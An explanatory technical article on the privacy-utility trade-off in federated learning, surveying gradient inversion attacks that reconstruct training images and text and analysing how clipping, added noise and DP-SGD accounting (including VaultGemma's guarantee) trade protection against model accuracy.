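# The privacy-utility trade-off in gradient perturbation defences

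## How shared gradients reveal training data

In federated learning, many parties train one model together. Each party keeps its photographs, messages or medical records and sends out only a gradient, a list of numbers describing how the model should change. An observer can often reconstruct the data from the gradient. In gradient perturbation, each party alters its gradient before sending it, for instance by adding noise. This helps hide the data but usually makes the model less accurate, which is the privacy-utility trade-off.

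### One round of federated learning

A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Moving the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient therefore lowers the loss. The learning rate, $\eta$, controls the size of the step.

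Federated learning spreads this work over many machines. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) described the standard version, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In each round, a server sends the current weights $w_t$ to a random fraction of the participants, called clients. Each selected client $k$ computes an update from its own $n_k$ examples and returns it. The server then combines the updates, counting clients with more examples more heavily.

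In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, client $k$ sends the gradient $g_k$ of the loss on its data, and the server takes one step for everybody, where $n$ is the total number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

In FedAvg (federated averaging), each client takes several steps on its own data before returning its changed weights. This saves bandwidth, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication. A client with 600 examples that goes through them five times in batches of 50 takes 60 steps per round. The server can subtract the weights it sent from the weights it receives to get the sum of 60 gradients, each computed at slightly different weights, multiplied by $-\eta$. If the client takes only one step, the same subtraction lets the server recover the FedSGD gradient exactly, so sending weights instead of gradients does not by itself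 hide anything.

McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. Only the first claim is a theorem, and it still allows an update to contain all the information in the data. They also described a bad case. In a simple text model with one input per dictionary word, the nonzero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

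### Recovering an input by division

A single neuron in a linear layer shows why gradients leak. The neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds a constant, the bias: $z = w \cdot x + b$. Let $e$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $z$; this is the neuron's error. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = e\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = e.$$

The weight gradient is the error times the input, and the bias gradient is the error alone, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input. Suppose the private input is (0.2, 0.9) and the error is 0.5. The client then shares a weight gradient of (0.10, 0.45) and a bias gradient of 0.5. An attacker divides 0.10 and 0.45 by 0.5 to recover 0.2 and 0.9. The attacker can do this without knowing the label or guessing, as long as the error is not zero.

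Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that the input to any fully connected layer (one in which every neuron receives every input) can be computed from the gradients in this way, whatever the rest of the network looks like. Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers and have a fully connected layer only at the end. In these networks, the division yields the network's internal summary of the picture, and recovering the picture itself takes more work.

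Batching can also prevent exact recovery, because the gradients of several examples are summed. If a second example, (0.6, 0.1) with error 0.3, is added to the one above, the summed weight gradient is (0.28, 0.48) and the summed bias gradient is 0.8. Dividing the first by the second gives (0.35, 0.60), a blend that matches neither example. But many networks use ReLU neurons, which have zero output and zero error whenever $z$ is negative. If only one example in the batch activates a given neuron, the division at that neuron recovers that example's input exactly.

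Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, apply this repeatedly. They recover an example that is alone at some neuron, then compute its contribution to the whole gradient and subtract it. When two examples activated the same neuron, subtracting one lets them recover the other. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset, the method exactly recovered 94.7% of a batch of 128 and 17.5% of a batch of 256. It requires a fully connected first layer, and the tests used freshly initialised weights and a single round of FedSGD, so the result applies more directly to small networks for tabular data than to a typical image classifier.

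### Searching for an input with the same gradient

Where division fails, an attacker can guess and correct. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the method. The attacker knows the current weights, because every participant has them, and starts from a random dummy input $x'$ and a random dummy label $y'$. The attacker computes the gradient that this dummy would produce, compares it with the shared gradient $g$, and adjusts the dummy to shrink the difference:

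$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| \nabla_w \ell(x', y') - g \right\|^2$$

This attack reverses training by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input. Zhu and colleagues recovered small images almost pixel for pixel, and recovered sentences nearly word for word from the gradients of the language model BERT. Their setup made recovery easier, though, because the weights were random and they had replaced the image network's ReLUs with smooth activation functions so that the search would work.

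Geiping and colleagues got the search to work on ordinary trained networks. Gradients shrink as a network learns, but their direction still carries information about the input, so they matched the direction and ignored the length:

$$\min_{x} \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w \ell(x,y),\, g\rangle}{\|\nabla_w \ell(x,y)\|\,\|g\|} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The last term, total variation, penalises speckle by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. An attack using this objective reconstructed recognisable photographs from the gradients of a trained 152-layer classifier. When the attack used the averaged gradient of 100 small images, most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still clearly showed the object.

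One reason a matching gradient should mean a matching picture is that the gradient can contain far more numbers than the picture. ResNet-18, a common classifier, has about 11.7 million weights, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the gradient has more entries than 77 such photographs put together. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, proved that once the batch contains more numbers than the gradient, different batches can produce the same gradient, and no attacker can tell them apart. In their tests, reconstruction became difficult long before that point, at batches of around 30 images or resolutions of around 64 by 64.

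An image prior is the attacker's general knowledge of what pictures look like, which helps in choosing among candidates whose gradients match about equally well. Total variation is a weak prior, and dropping it hardly changed the results of Geiping and colleagues. A much stronger one is a generator $G$, a network trained on public images to turn a short vector $z$ into a realistic picture. In the formulation of *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), the attacker searches over $z$ instead of pixels, which leaves far fewer unknowns. Generative adversarial networks and diffusion models can both serve as the generator, and according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), they have improved reconstruction quality.

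A generator can also produce details that were not in the original image. When Du and colleagues reconstructed photographs of clocks, they recovered the outline of the clock but not the time it showed. Their generator-based attack also did badly on pictures unlike those in the generator's training set. A sharp reconstruction is therefore weaker evidence of leakage than it looks, unless the private details are right.

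### Honest-but-curious and malicious servers

The attacks so far need only an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. In Geiping and colleagues' version, the server may store each user's update and study it separately. It may not change the architecture to suit the attack or send out false weights, so clients see nothing unusual.

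Such a server can now recover text from a modern language model's gradients. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with about four billion weights. The attack again starts from the linear layer, whose weight gradient is a sum of token vectors multiplied by errors (a token is a word or part of a word). The vectors of the private text must therefore lie in a small subspace, which the attacker can work out from the gradient. The attacker searches for tokens whose vectors fall in that subspace at successive layers, working from the first position in the sentence to the last. With no defence, the overlap between recovered and true tokens was about 99% for batches of up to four 16-token sequences and 92% for eight.

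A malicious server can send out weights designed for extraction. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) point all first-layer neurons in the same direction and give each a different bias, which divides the space of possible inputs into parallel slices. Rescaling the gradients of two neighbouring neurons and subtracting one from the other leaves only the contribution of the records in the slice between them. In later rounds, the server divides the occupied slices more finely until each contains a single record. In their main experiment, the server recovered all 2,048 of one client's income records in 11 rounds. Du and colleagues consider this kind of tampering unrealistic because clients could detect it too easily. Studies also disagree on how serious the honest-but-curious threat is in practice.

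### Measuring leakage and utility

Researchers score a reconstruction by comparing it with the original.

| Measure | What it compares | Score of a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Average squared difference between pixel values | 0 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | The same error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels | Infinite |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows | 1 |
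| LPIPS | Internal responses of a trained vision network to the two images | 0 |
| Share of samples recovered | Number of examples that match an original, out of the batch | 100% |

For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is $10\log_{10}(1/\mathrm{MSE})$, so an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and an MSE of 0.0001 gives 40. In *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a malicious server that changes the model's weights but not its architecture reconstructed batches of 256 ImageNet photographs with an average PSNR of 41.6 decibels. The best earlier attack in the paper's comparison reached 14.9.

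These scores do not always match how good an image looks to a person. Geiping and colleagues found that their reconstructions from a trained network looked better than those from an untrained one, although the PSNR was lower (about 14 against 20). A mean score can also hide individual leaks. In their batch of 100 images, it would have hidden the few people whose pictures were recovered. LPIPS is meant to match human judgement more closely, and Du and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. By that standard, FedAvg gives some protection by itself. In one of their tests, on batches of four small images, LPIPS rose from 0.02 after one local step to 0.25 after eight. Geiping and colleagues had seen no loss of quality after 100 local steps, but they used a single image and a learning rate of 0.0001, at which the weights probably barely changed. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*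 (2022) presents an attack designed for FedAvg that recovered data after several local passes, each with several batches.

Utility is how well the trained model does its task, usually measured as the share of correct answers on test data it has not seen. Utility loss is the drop in that measure compared with the same training without the defence.

### Differential privacy

All the leakage scores depend on the attack that somebody happened to run. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a guarantee about the training procedure itself. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

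$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

An observer would be almost as likely to draw the same conclusion from the output without your data. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, an outcome with a 1% chance without your data has at most a 2.7% chance with it. Smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the bound, and it should be far below one divided by the number of people in the data. The inequality holds against every attack, known or unknown. At large $\varepsilon$ the guarantee is very weak, though a particular attack may still fail. When $\varepsilon = 8$, for example, your data could make an outcome up to $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as likely.

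### The trade-off curve

Most defences have a strength setting, such as the amount of noise. A defence's trade-off curve shows the best utility it reaches at each level of protection. Zhu and colleagues measured a rough curve in 2019. Their image classifier scored 76.3% without a defence, 73.3% with noise of variance 0.001 in the gradients, and 45.3% with variance 0.01. Only the larger amount of noise stopped their attack.

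When researchers measure protection by running an attack, the privacy-utility curve depends on both the defence and the attack. A better attack can show that a setting that looked safe is unsafe, even though the model's accuracy has not changed. The relevant test is therefore an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. A curve that uses $\varepsilon$ to measure protection does not change when attacks improve.

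An experiment can test whether a given defence has a privacy-utility trade-off curve by increasing the defence's strength, running the best available attacks, and measuring whether accuracy falls. Experiments cannot establish that every possible defence must have one, because the next defence may behave differently. That claim needs a proof that defines protection, utility and the attacker's knowledge in advance. A single defence that met those definitions in full without losing any utility would refute the claim. The two extremes, sending the raw gradient and sending pure noise, leave open whether something in between could keep both the data private and the model accurate.

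## What added noise does to the attack and to training

To try to balance privacy and utility, a client usually shortens its gradient if it is too long, then adds random noise. The loss of utility and the gain in privacy both depend on how large the noise is relative to the gradient. That ratio is different for an attacker who studies one client than for a model that learns from many.

### Clipping and adding noise

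The client first clips its gradient $g$ to a maximum length $a$:

$$\bar g = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{a}{\|g\|}\right)$$

If $a = 1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. For each of the $m$ entries, the client then draws an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $a\sigma$, adds it, and sends the result:

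$$g' = \bar g + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, a^2\sigma^2 I_m)$$

The noise scales with $a$ because it has to cover the most that any one client can contribute, which is $a$. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the standard method of private training, clips the gradient of each example separately and then adds noise once, to their sum. Clipping caps the length of each gradient, which makes an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee possible.

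Clipping a single gradient does little to hide the data, because it leaves the direction unchanged and many attacks match only the direction. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, attacked updates that clients had built up over 100 local steps on images of handwritten characters. They reached a PSNR of 24.3 decibels when clients clipped each example's gradient to a maximum length of 4, and 24.2 without clipping, though many of these gradients may already have been shorter than 4.

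Clipping can still bias training. Suppose one client's gradient is $+4$ along some direction and another's is $-1$. Their average is $+1.5$. After clipping to length 1 they cancel, so the model stops moving even though the loss could still fall.

### One noisy gradient and the average of a hundred

Take a ResNet-18 with ten output classes, which has about 11.2 million weights, and let $a = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.001$. Noise of 0.001 per entry sounds negligible. But a gradient of length 1 spread over 11.2 million entries has a typical entry of only 0.0003, so the noise is about three times as large as the signal in each. The total length of the noise is very close to

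$$a\sigma\sqrt{m} = 0.001 \times \sqrt{11{,}200{,}000} \approx 3.3.$$

In so many dimensions, random noise is almost exactly perpendicular to any fixed gradient. By Pythagoras, the noisy gradient has length $\sqrt{1 + 11.2} \approx 3.5$, and its cosine with the true gradient is $1/3.5 \approx 0.29$, so the angle between them is about 73 degrees.

If 100 clients with similar gradients do the same and the server averages what they send, the shared signal keeps its length of 1. The independent noises partly cancel, so their average is a tenth as long as one client's noise, about 0.33. The cosine rises to $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.112} \approx 0.95$, an angle of about 18 degrees.

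Noise can work as a defence because it disrupts the attack more than it disrupts training. An honest-but-curious server trying to reconstruct one client's photographs has to use a gradient that is mostly noise, while the model still moves in nearly the right direction. Averaging over rounds also helps the model, since small steps along a steady gradient add up faster than the random errors do. If the server can see only the sum of the clients' updates, each client can add less noise.

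The gap depends on the clients' gradients pointing in similar directions. If the 100 gradients were perpendicular to one another, their average would have a length of only 0.1, and the cosine would fall back to 0.29. Averaging therefore helps less when clients have very different data.

### Where training stops

To see what the remaining noise costs, suppose that the loss $L(w)$ is strongly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with curvature of at least $c$ in every direction. Let $l$ be the largest rate at which its gradient changes as the weights move, and $\eta$ the learning rate. Let $\mu$ measure how much of the true gradient survives, on average, in the defended one. For zero-mean noise without clipping, $\mu = 1$. Finally, let $M$ be the part of the noise variance that stays constant when gradients shrink. If the learning rate is small enough, one step changes the expected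 loss by at most

$$-\frac{\eta\mu}{2}\,\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2 \;+\; \frac{\eta^2 l M}{2}.$$

The first term is progress and the second is damage from the noise. Strong convexity makes the squared gradient at least $2c$ times the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss $L^*$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w_{t+1}) - L^*] \;\le\; (1 - \eta c \mu)\,\mathbb{E}[L(w_t) - L^*] + \frac{\eta^2 l M}{2}.$$

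Each step removes a fixed fraction of the gap and adds back a fixed amount. In the long run the two balance, at a gap of

$$\frac{\eta\, l\, M}{2 c \mu}.$$

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* applies this standard result to defended gradients. The formula is an upper bound, so it does not prove that noise stops training short of the minimum. For a quadratic loss, however, an exact calculation shows that the loss settles about $\eta M/4$ above its minimum when the noise is the same size in every direction and the learning rate is small.

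The damage comes from the squared length of the noise, so $M$ must be the total variance over all $m$ coordinates, $m a^2 \sigma^2$. The paper's theorem for DP-SGD uses $a^2\sigma^2$, which omits a factor of $m$, although its reconstruction proof uses a noise length of $a\sigma\sqrt{m}$. For the ResNet-18, the correction raises $M$ from 0.000001 to 11.2. Averaging over $K$ clients divides $M$ by $K$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the quadratic floor $\eta M/4$ is 0.28 with one client and 0.0028 with a hundred.

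The loss of a real network is generally not convex, so the same argument bounds the average squared gradient instead of the loss. This bound has a floor of $\eta l M/\mu$, which still grows in proportion to $M$. Counting all $m$ coordinates may overstate the harm to a real network, because noise does not raise the loss along directions in which the loss is flat.

A lower learning rate lowers the floor that the noise sets on the training loss. It also slows progress, so training needs more rounds, and the attacker sees another noisy gradient in each round.

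Fixed noise hurts most late in training because progress shrinks with the square of the gradient, while the damage from the noise stays the same. In the ResNet-18 example, as the clients' common gradient shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the cosine of the 100-client average drops from 0.95 to 0.29. At a gradient of 0.01, the cosine is 0.03. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* reports this pattern in a real training run, where DP-SGD behaved much like ordinary training at first, but then its cosine dropped and its accuracy fell behind.

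### What the noise guarantees against exact matching

The other side of the trade-off needs a link between errors in the gradient and errors in the picture. Let $G(x)$ be the gradient that input $x$ produces at the current weights. Let $l_g$ be the Lipschitz constant of $G$, the most that the gradient can change per unit of change in the input:

$$\|G(x') - G(x)\| \le l_g\,\|x' - x\|$$

Suppose that the attacker finds an input $x'$ whose gradient equals the noisy gradient exactly. Then $G(x') - G(x)$ is the noise itself, and

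$$\|x' - x\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|\xi\|}{l_g} \;\approx\; \frac{a\sigma\sqrt{m}}{l_g}.$$

Call this guaranteed error $D$. With $\mu = 1$ and $K$ clients, putting $D$ into the formula for the floor gives a trade-off curve:

$$\text{loss floor} = \frac{\eta\, l\, l_g^2}{2cK}\, D^2$$

Doubling the guaranteed error quadruples the floor, and more clients make the same protection cheaper.

The guaranteed error can be too small to hide the private picture. Suppose $l_g = 1$ and the picture is 32 by 32 pixels in colour, which is 3,072 values between 0 and 1. An error of length 3.3 spread over these values gives a PSNR of about 24 decibels, at which the picture can still be perfectly recognisable. A larger $l_g$ lowers the guaranteed error further.

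The proof also applies only to an attacker who matches the noisy gradient exactly, which is normally impossible. It assumes that every possible gradient comes from some input, but 3,072 pixel values cannot produce every combination of 11.2 million gradient entries. The gradients of real inputs form a thin surface in a much larger space, and random noise almost certainly pushes the shared gradient off that surface.

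### How attackers get around the noise

The attacker can look for the input whose gradient is closest to the noisy one, and being unable to match the noise helps. Small changes to the picture move its gradient in at most $d = 3{,}072$ independent directions. Noise in the other 11.2 million or so directions worsens every candidate's fit by the same amount, so it does not affect which one fits best. Only the noise along those $d$ directions matters, and its length is $a\sigma\sqrt{d} \approx 0.055$, about a sixtieth of the total.

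An attacker with a list of candidate pictures can do better. Only the noise along the line joining two candidates' gradients affects the choice between them, and its standard deviation is $a\sigma = 0.001$, however many weights the model has. If the two gradients are 0.01 apart, an attacker who picks the one closer to the noisy gradient is wrong about once in 3.5 million tries.

| What the attacker does | Noise that matters | Size in the example |
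|---|---|---|
| Matches the noisy gradient exactly | $a\sigma\sqrt{m}$ | 3.3 |
| Finds the picture with the closest gradient | $a\sigma\sqrt{d}$ | 0.055 |
| Chooses between two known pictures | $a\sigma$ | 0.001 |

Giving a model more weights increases the total noise added to its gradient, which makes training harder but doesn't necessarily hide the training picture any better. This analysis assumes the best case for the attacker. In practice, a search for the picture can get stuck, and the attacker's list of candidates may not include the true picture.

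*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) uses the candidate approach against DP-SGD. Its attack computes how probable each candidate is given all the noisy gradients released during training, then averages the candidates, weighted by those probabilities. For a given list of candidates, this average has the smallest expected squared error, and it need not reproduce any of the noisy gradients.

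Attackers without such a list can use the structure of the gradient. Without noise, a batch of $B$ examples gives a fully connected layer a weight gradient with at most $B$ independent directions, the kind of structure that *TIGER* uses to recover text. Noise adds components in all the other directions. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, keep the $B$ strongest directions, which discards much of the noise, and steer the search towards images that fit them. One version of their method divides weight gradients by bias gradients, as in the simplest attack on a single neuron. Under noise, this division becomes very inaccurate when the bias gradient is close to zero, so they weight each result by the square of the bias gradient. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size, because moderately overestimating it generally kept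 reconstructions as good or improved them.

Some noise remains after all this. It does the most harm to details that barely affect the gradient, such as fine speckle. An image prior helps here because realistic pictures contain little speckle. Diffusion models are an obvious choice of prior, since they are trained to remove noise from pictures.

The attack in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a random image. At each step, the diffusion model estimates a clean version of the current image. The attacker computes the gradient that this estimate would produce, compares it with the noisy shared gradient, and adjusts the next image to reduce the difference.

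Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2026), in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser*, use a related model, which takes any image and computes the change needed to make it more realistic. A natural image needs only a small change, so they add the squared size of the change to the attacker's objective as a penalty. The model's training data need not resemble the victim's, and they report that the attack remains effective under noise, clipping and sparsification. *GUIDE* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model as a denoiser specialised for whichever inversion attack the attacker is already running.

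### Results with noise from 2019 to 2026

In the first tests, noise seemed to work as a defence only by ruining the model. Zhu and colleagues tried two types of noise at four strengths on the CIFAR-100 dataset, where their classifier scored 76.3% without a defence.

| Noise variance | Accuracy, Gaussian | Accuracy, Laplacian | Did noise stop the 2019 attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 75.6% | 75.6% | No |
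| 0.001 | 73.3% | 73.4% | No, but the images had artefacts |
| 0.01 | 45.3% | 46.2% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1% or less | 1% or less | Yes |

The type of noise hardly mattered. Accuracy fell by 28 points between the noise settings of 0.001 and 0.01, and the table has no settings in between, so a usable compromise could have existed there. The attack also did not account for noise and was set up to match the noisy gradient as closely as possible.

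Meng and colleagues tested their diffusion attack over the same range of variances on photographs of faces, with one photograph per gradient. It reached 41.1 decibels without noise, 28.0 at a variance of 0.0001, 24.1 at 0.001, 15.0 at 0.01 and 9.0 at 0.1. At 0.01, the 2019 attack reached 6.6 decibels on the same task and the best earlier attack 13.9. Meng and colleagues conclude that simple noise is not enough to keep gradients private. Noise was more effective in their tests than this conclusion implies, since a variance of 0.01 lowered the diffusion attack's result by 26 decibels and left it only about one decibel above the best earlier attack.

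Even the 15.0 overstates how well the attack would work in practice. During each attack the picture improved and then got worse as the search began to fit the noise, and the paper reports the peak score. Finding the peak requires the original photograph, which a real attacker doesn't have. The diffusion model was also trained on photographs of faces, which gave it an advantage in a test on faces. The effect of a given noise variance depends on the length of the gradient, so these scores can't be compared with the 2019 accuracies, which come from a different network.

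Strong noise has defeated other recent attacks too. *SOMP* (2026) describes an attack that recovers text from the GPT-2 language model's gradients. Its success fell rapidly as noise grew, and it eventually failed even on single sentences. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* found that strong noise effectively protected vision transformers that train only a small set of added weights. These models share far fewer gradient entries, so an attacker has less data for averaging out the noise.

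Adding noise is a useful defence only if the model can still learn under enough noise to stop the attack. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* measured accuracy and attack quality for a ResNet-18 on the image dataset CIFAR-10. With $\sigma = 0.001$, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.1%, while the SSIM of the strongest attack, a generative method named CI-Net, fell only from 0.99 to 0.94. With $\sigma = 0.004$, accuracy fell to 85.1% and CI-Net's SSIM to 0.29. The lighter noise thus caused most of the accuracy loss but gave little protection, which is a reason to distrust light noise. These tests used only three clients, so the model benefited little from averaging across clients, which reduces the effect of noise on accuracy.

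The timing of the noise also matters. In one of Xia and colleagues' tests, clients clipped and added noise at each local step and then sent the total, so some of the noise cancelled before the update left the client. Raising the noise a hundredfold, from $\sigma = 0.000048$ to 0.0048, lowered the PSNR only from 23.9 to 23.5 dB. The PSNR then fell to 19.0 dB at 0.048 and 15.6 dB at 0.48, though for those two levels Xia and colleagues retuned the attack with stronger smoothing and smaller steps. They did not measure the effect on the model's accuracy.

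### Noise on a language model

Fine-tuning a language model is a hard case for noise. The model has already learned from a huge body of text, so its gradients on a new task are small from the start, as they are at the end of training. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, using the 8,551 training sentences in CoLA. They measured utility with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. Without a defence, BERT scored 0.77.

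The Grab attack alternates between adjusting the token vectors to match the gradient and searching for the best order of the recovered tokens. It also adapts to defences. Under pruning, which sets the smallest gradient entries to zero, the attacker can see where the zeros are and set the same entries of the dummy gradient to zero before comparing the two gradients.

| Share of entries removed | MCC | Words recovered, ignoring the zeros | Words recovered, copying the zeros |
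|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.72 | 0.8% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.9% | 89.4% |
| 95% | 0.61 | 0.9% | 87.6% |
| 99% | 0.45 | 0.7% | 85.9% |

With no defence, Grab recovered about 88% of the words in single sentences, measured by ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words. Pruning hid almost nothing, even at a setting that greatly reduced the model's performance. A test that used only the version of the attack that ignored the zeros would have suggested that removing 75% of the gradient entries gave nearly complete protection and lowered MCC by 0.05.

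Noise leaves no pattern of zeros for the attacker to copy, but the attacker can adapt to the clipping that comes before it. If the client's gradients and the dummy gradients differ in length, the attacker rescales the dummy gradients to match. With this change, Feng and colleagues recovered substantial amounts of text at almost every noise level they tried, while the model got steadily worse as the noise increased.

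| Noise level | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The experiments stopped at a noise level of 0.05 because the model was by then nearly useless. Even at that level, the formal guarantee was an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.4 million, far too large to offer meaningful privacy.

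## The price of a formal privacy guarantee

Noise left BERT nearly useless at an $\varepsilon$ of 2.4 million, yet in 2025 Google trained a working language model from scratch with an $\varepsilon$ of 2. Most of the difference comes from spreading the noise over a very large batch and using each example rarely. DP-SGD uses both to provide a formal privacy guarantee, but it reduces accuracy and requires more computing power and data.

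### How DP-SGD turns noise into a guarantee

Each step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch at random. Each of the $N$ training examples enters with probability $q$, independently of the others, so the batch has $B = qN$ examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient of every example separately. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $a$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients $\bar g_i$, add Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, and divide by $B$.
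5. Update the weights with the result:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \xi\Big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, a^2\sigma^2 I_m)$$

Adding or removing one example moves the sum by at most $a$, whatever the example contains. An observer who wants to know whether the example was there has to tell apart two bell curves with standard deviation $a\sigma$ whose centres are at most $a$ apart. A convenient measure of what one such step gives away is $\rho = 1/(2\sigma^2)$, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). Losses measured this way simply add up. If an example takes part in $T$ steps, then $\rho = T/(2\sigma^2)$, and the whole run is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private with

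$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Random sampling lowers the total privacy loss, because each example is absent from most steps and the observer can't tell which ones. Accounting software computes the combined effect numerically.

The privacy guarantee of VaultGemma, a Google model with about one billion weights, depends on the noise, on how rarely each text sequence is used, and on an observer not knowing when it is used. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps with $\sigma = 0.614$. If every sequence had been used in every step, $\varepsilon$ would be above 130,000. But each batch held about 518,000 of roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so a typical sequence was used about four times. For an observer who knew which four steps used it, $\varepsilon$ would be about 25. Accounting for the observer's uncertainty about those steps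 brings $\varepsilon$ down to at most 2.0, with $\delta = 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

Noise added without this accounting has no stated $\varepsilon$. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues added noise to unclipped gradients. Without clipping, nothing limits how far one unusual example can move the sum, so there is no maximum change to compare the noise with. A client that clips but doesn't count its steps has an $\varepsilon$ only for each gradient, not for the whole training run.

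The guarantee also depends on what the observer sees. VaultGemma's guarantee covers people who see the model, while Google's computers handled the individual gradients. Noise that a server adds to the sum does not stop that server from reading each client's update. Clients have to add noise themselves or hide their updates from the server to protect against one that is honest-but-curious.

### One example or one client

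An $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers one example or all of a person's data. The steps above protect one example. If a patient has ten scans in the dataset, removing all ten can move the sum ten times as far as removing one, and $\rho$ for the patient can be 100 times $\rho$ for one scan.

To protect a whole client, the training procedure clips the client's entire update, after all its local steps, and scales the noise to the clipping bound. The guarantee then covers everything the client holds. It also makes it harder to keep the model accurate, because a million examples on a thousand phones give only a thousand updates over which to average out the noise.

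VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies separately to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents could enter the training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate sequence. In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in a single sequence but can learn one that appears in many. They add that protecting whole users would be better when the data clearly belong to particular users.

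### Where the accuracy goes

Clipping causes a bias that more data doesn't remove. If half of a million clients had gradients of $+4$ and half had $-1$, their gradients would still average to zero after clipping to length 1, instead of $1.5$. Raising the clipping bound $a$ reduces this bias but also raises the noise, which is proportional to $a$. In practice, researchers often set $a$ low. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, chose a bound that clipped most of their gradients. Once $a$ is below the length of every gradient, each example has the same influence on the update, however large the model's error on it. Lowering $a$ further shrinks signal and noise equally, and a higher learning rate compensates.

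The noise adds variance to each entry of the averaged gradient. Its standard deviation is $a\sigma/B$, which is usually larger than the variation from sampling a batch. McKenna and colleagues set $a = 1$, call this quantity the noise-batch ratio, and use it with model size and number of steps to predict how well a model will learn.

The privacy budget also limits the number of training steps. When each step leaks little, taking four times as many steps at the same $\varepsilon$ requires about twice as much noise in each. Non-private training can continue until accuracy stops improving, but Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, had to fix the number of passes through the data in advance for their private models. McKenna and colleagues found that extra computing power eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people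 and $\varepsilon = 1$, it stopped helping at about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations and a model of 114 million weights.

### What buys accuracy back

Larger batches help because the signal grows with the batch while the noise stays the same. Averaged over VaultGemma's batch, the noise had a total length of about 0.04 times the clipping bound. With a batch of 1,024 and the same $\sigma$, it would have been 19 times the bound. A smaller batch also leaks less, so Google could have lowered $\sigma$ somewhat, but not nearly enough to compensate. Larger batches need more computing power. Google used 2,048 chips, each running 64 rounds of computation per update, and shortened the training sequences to make the larger batches feasible.

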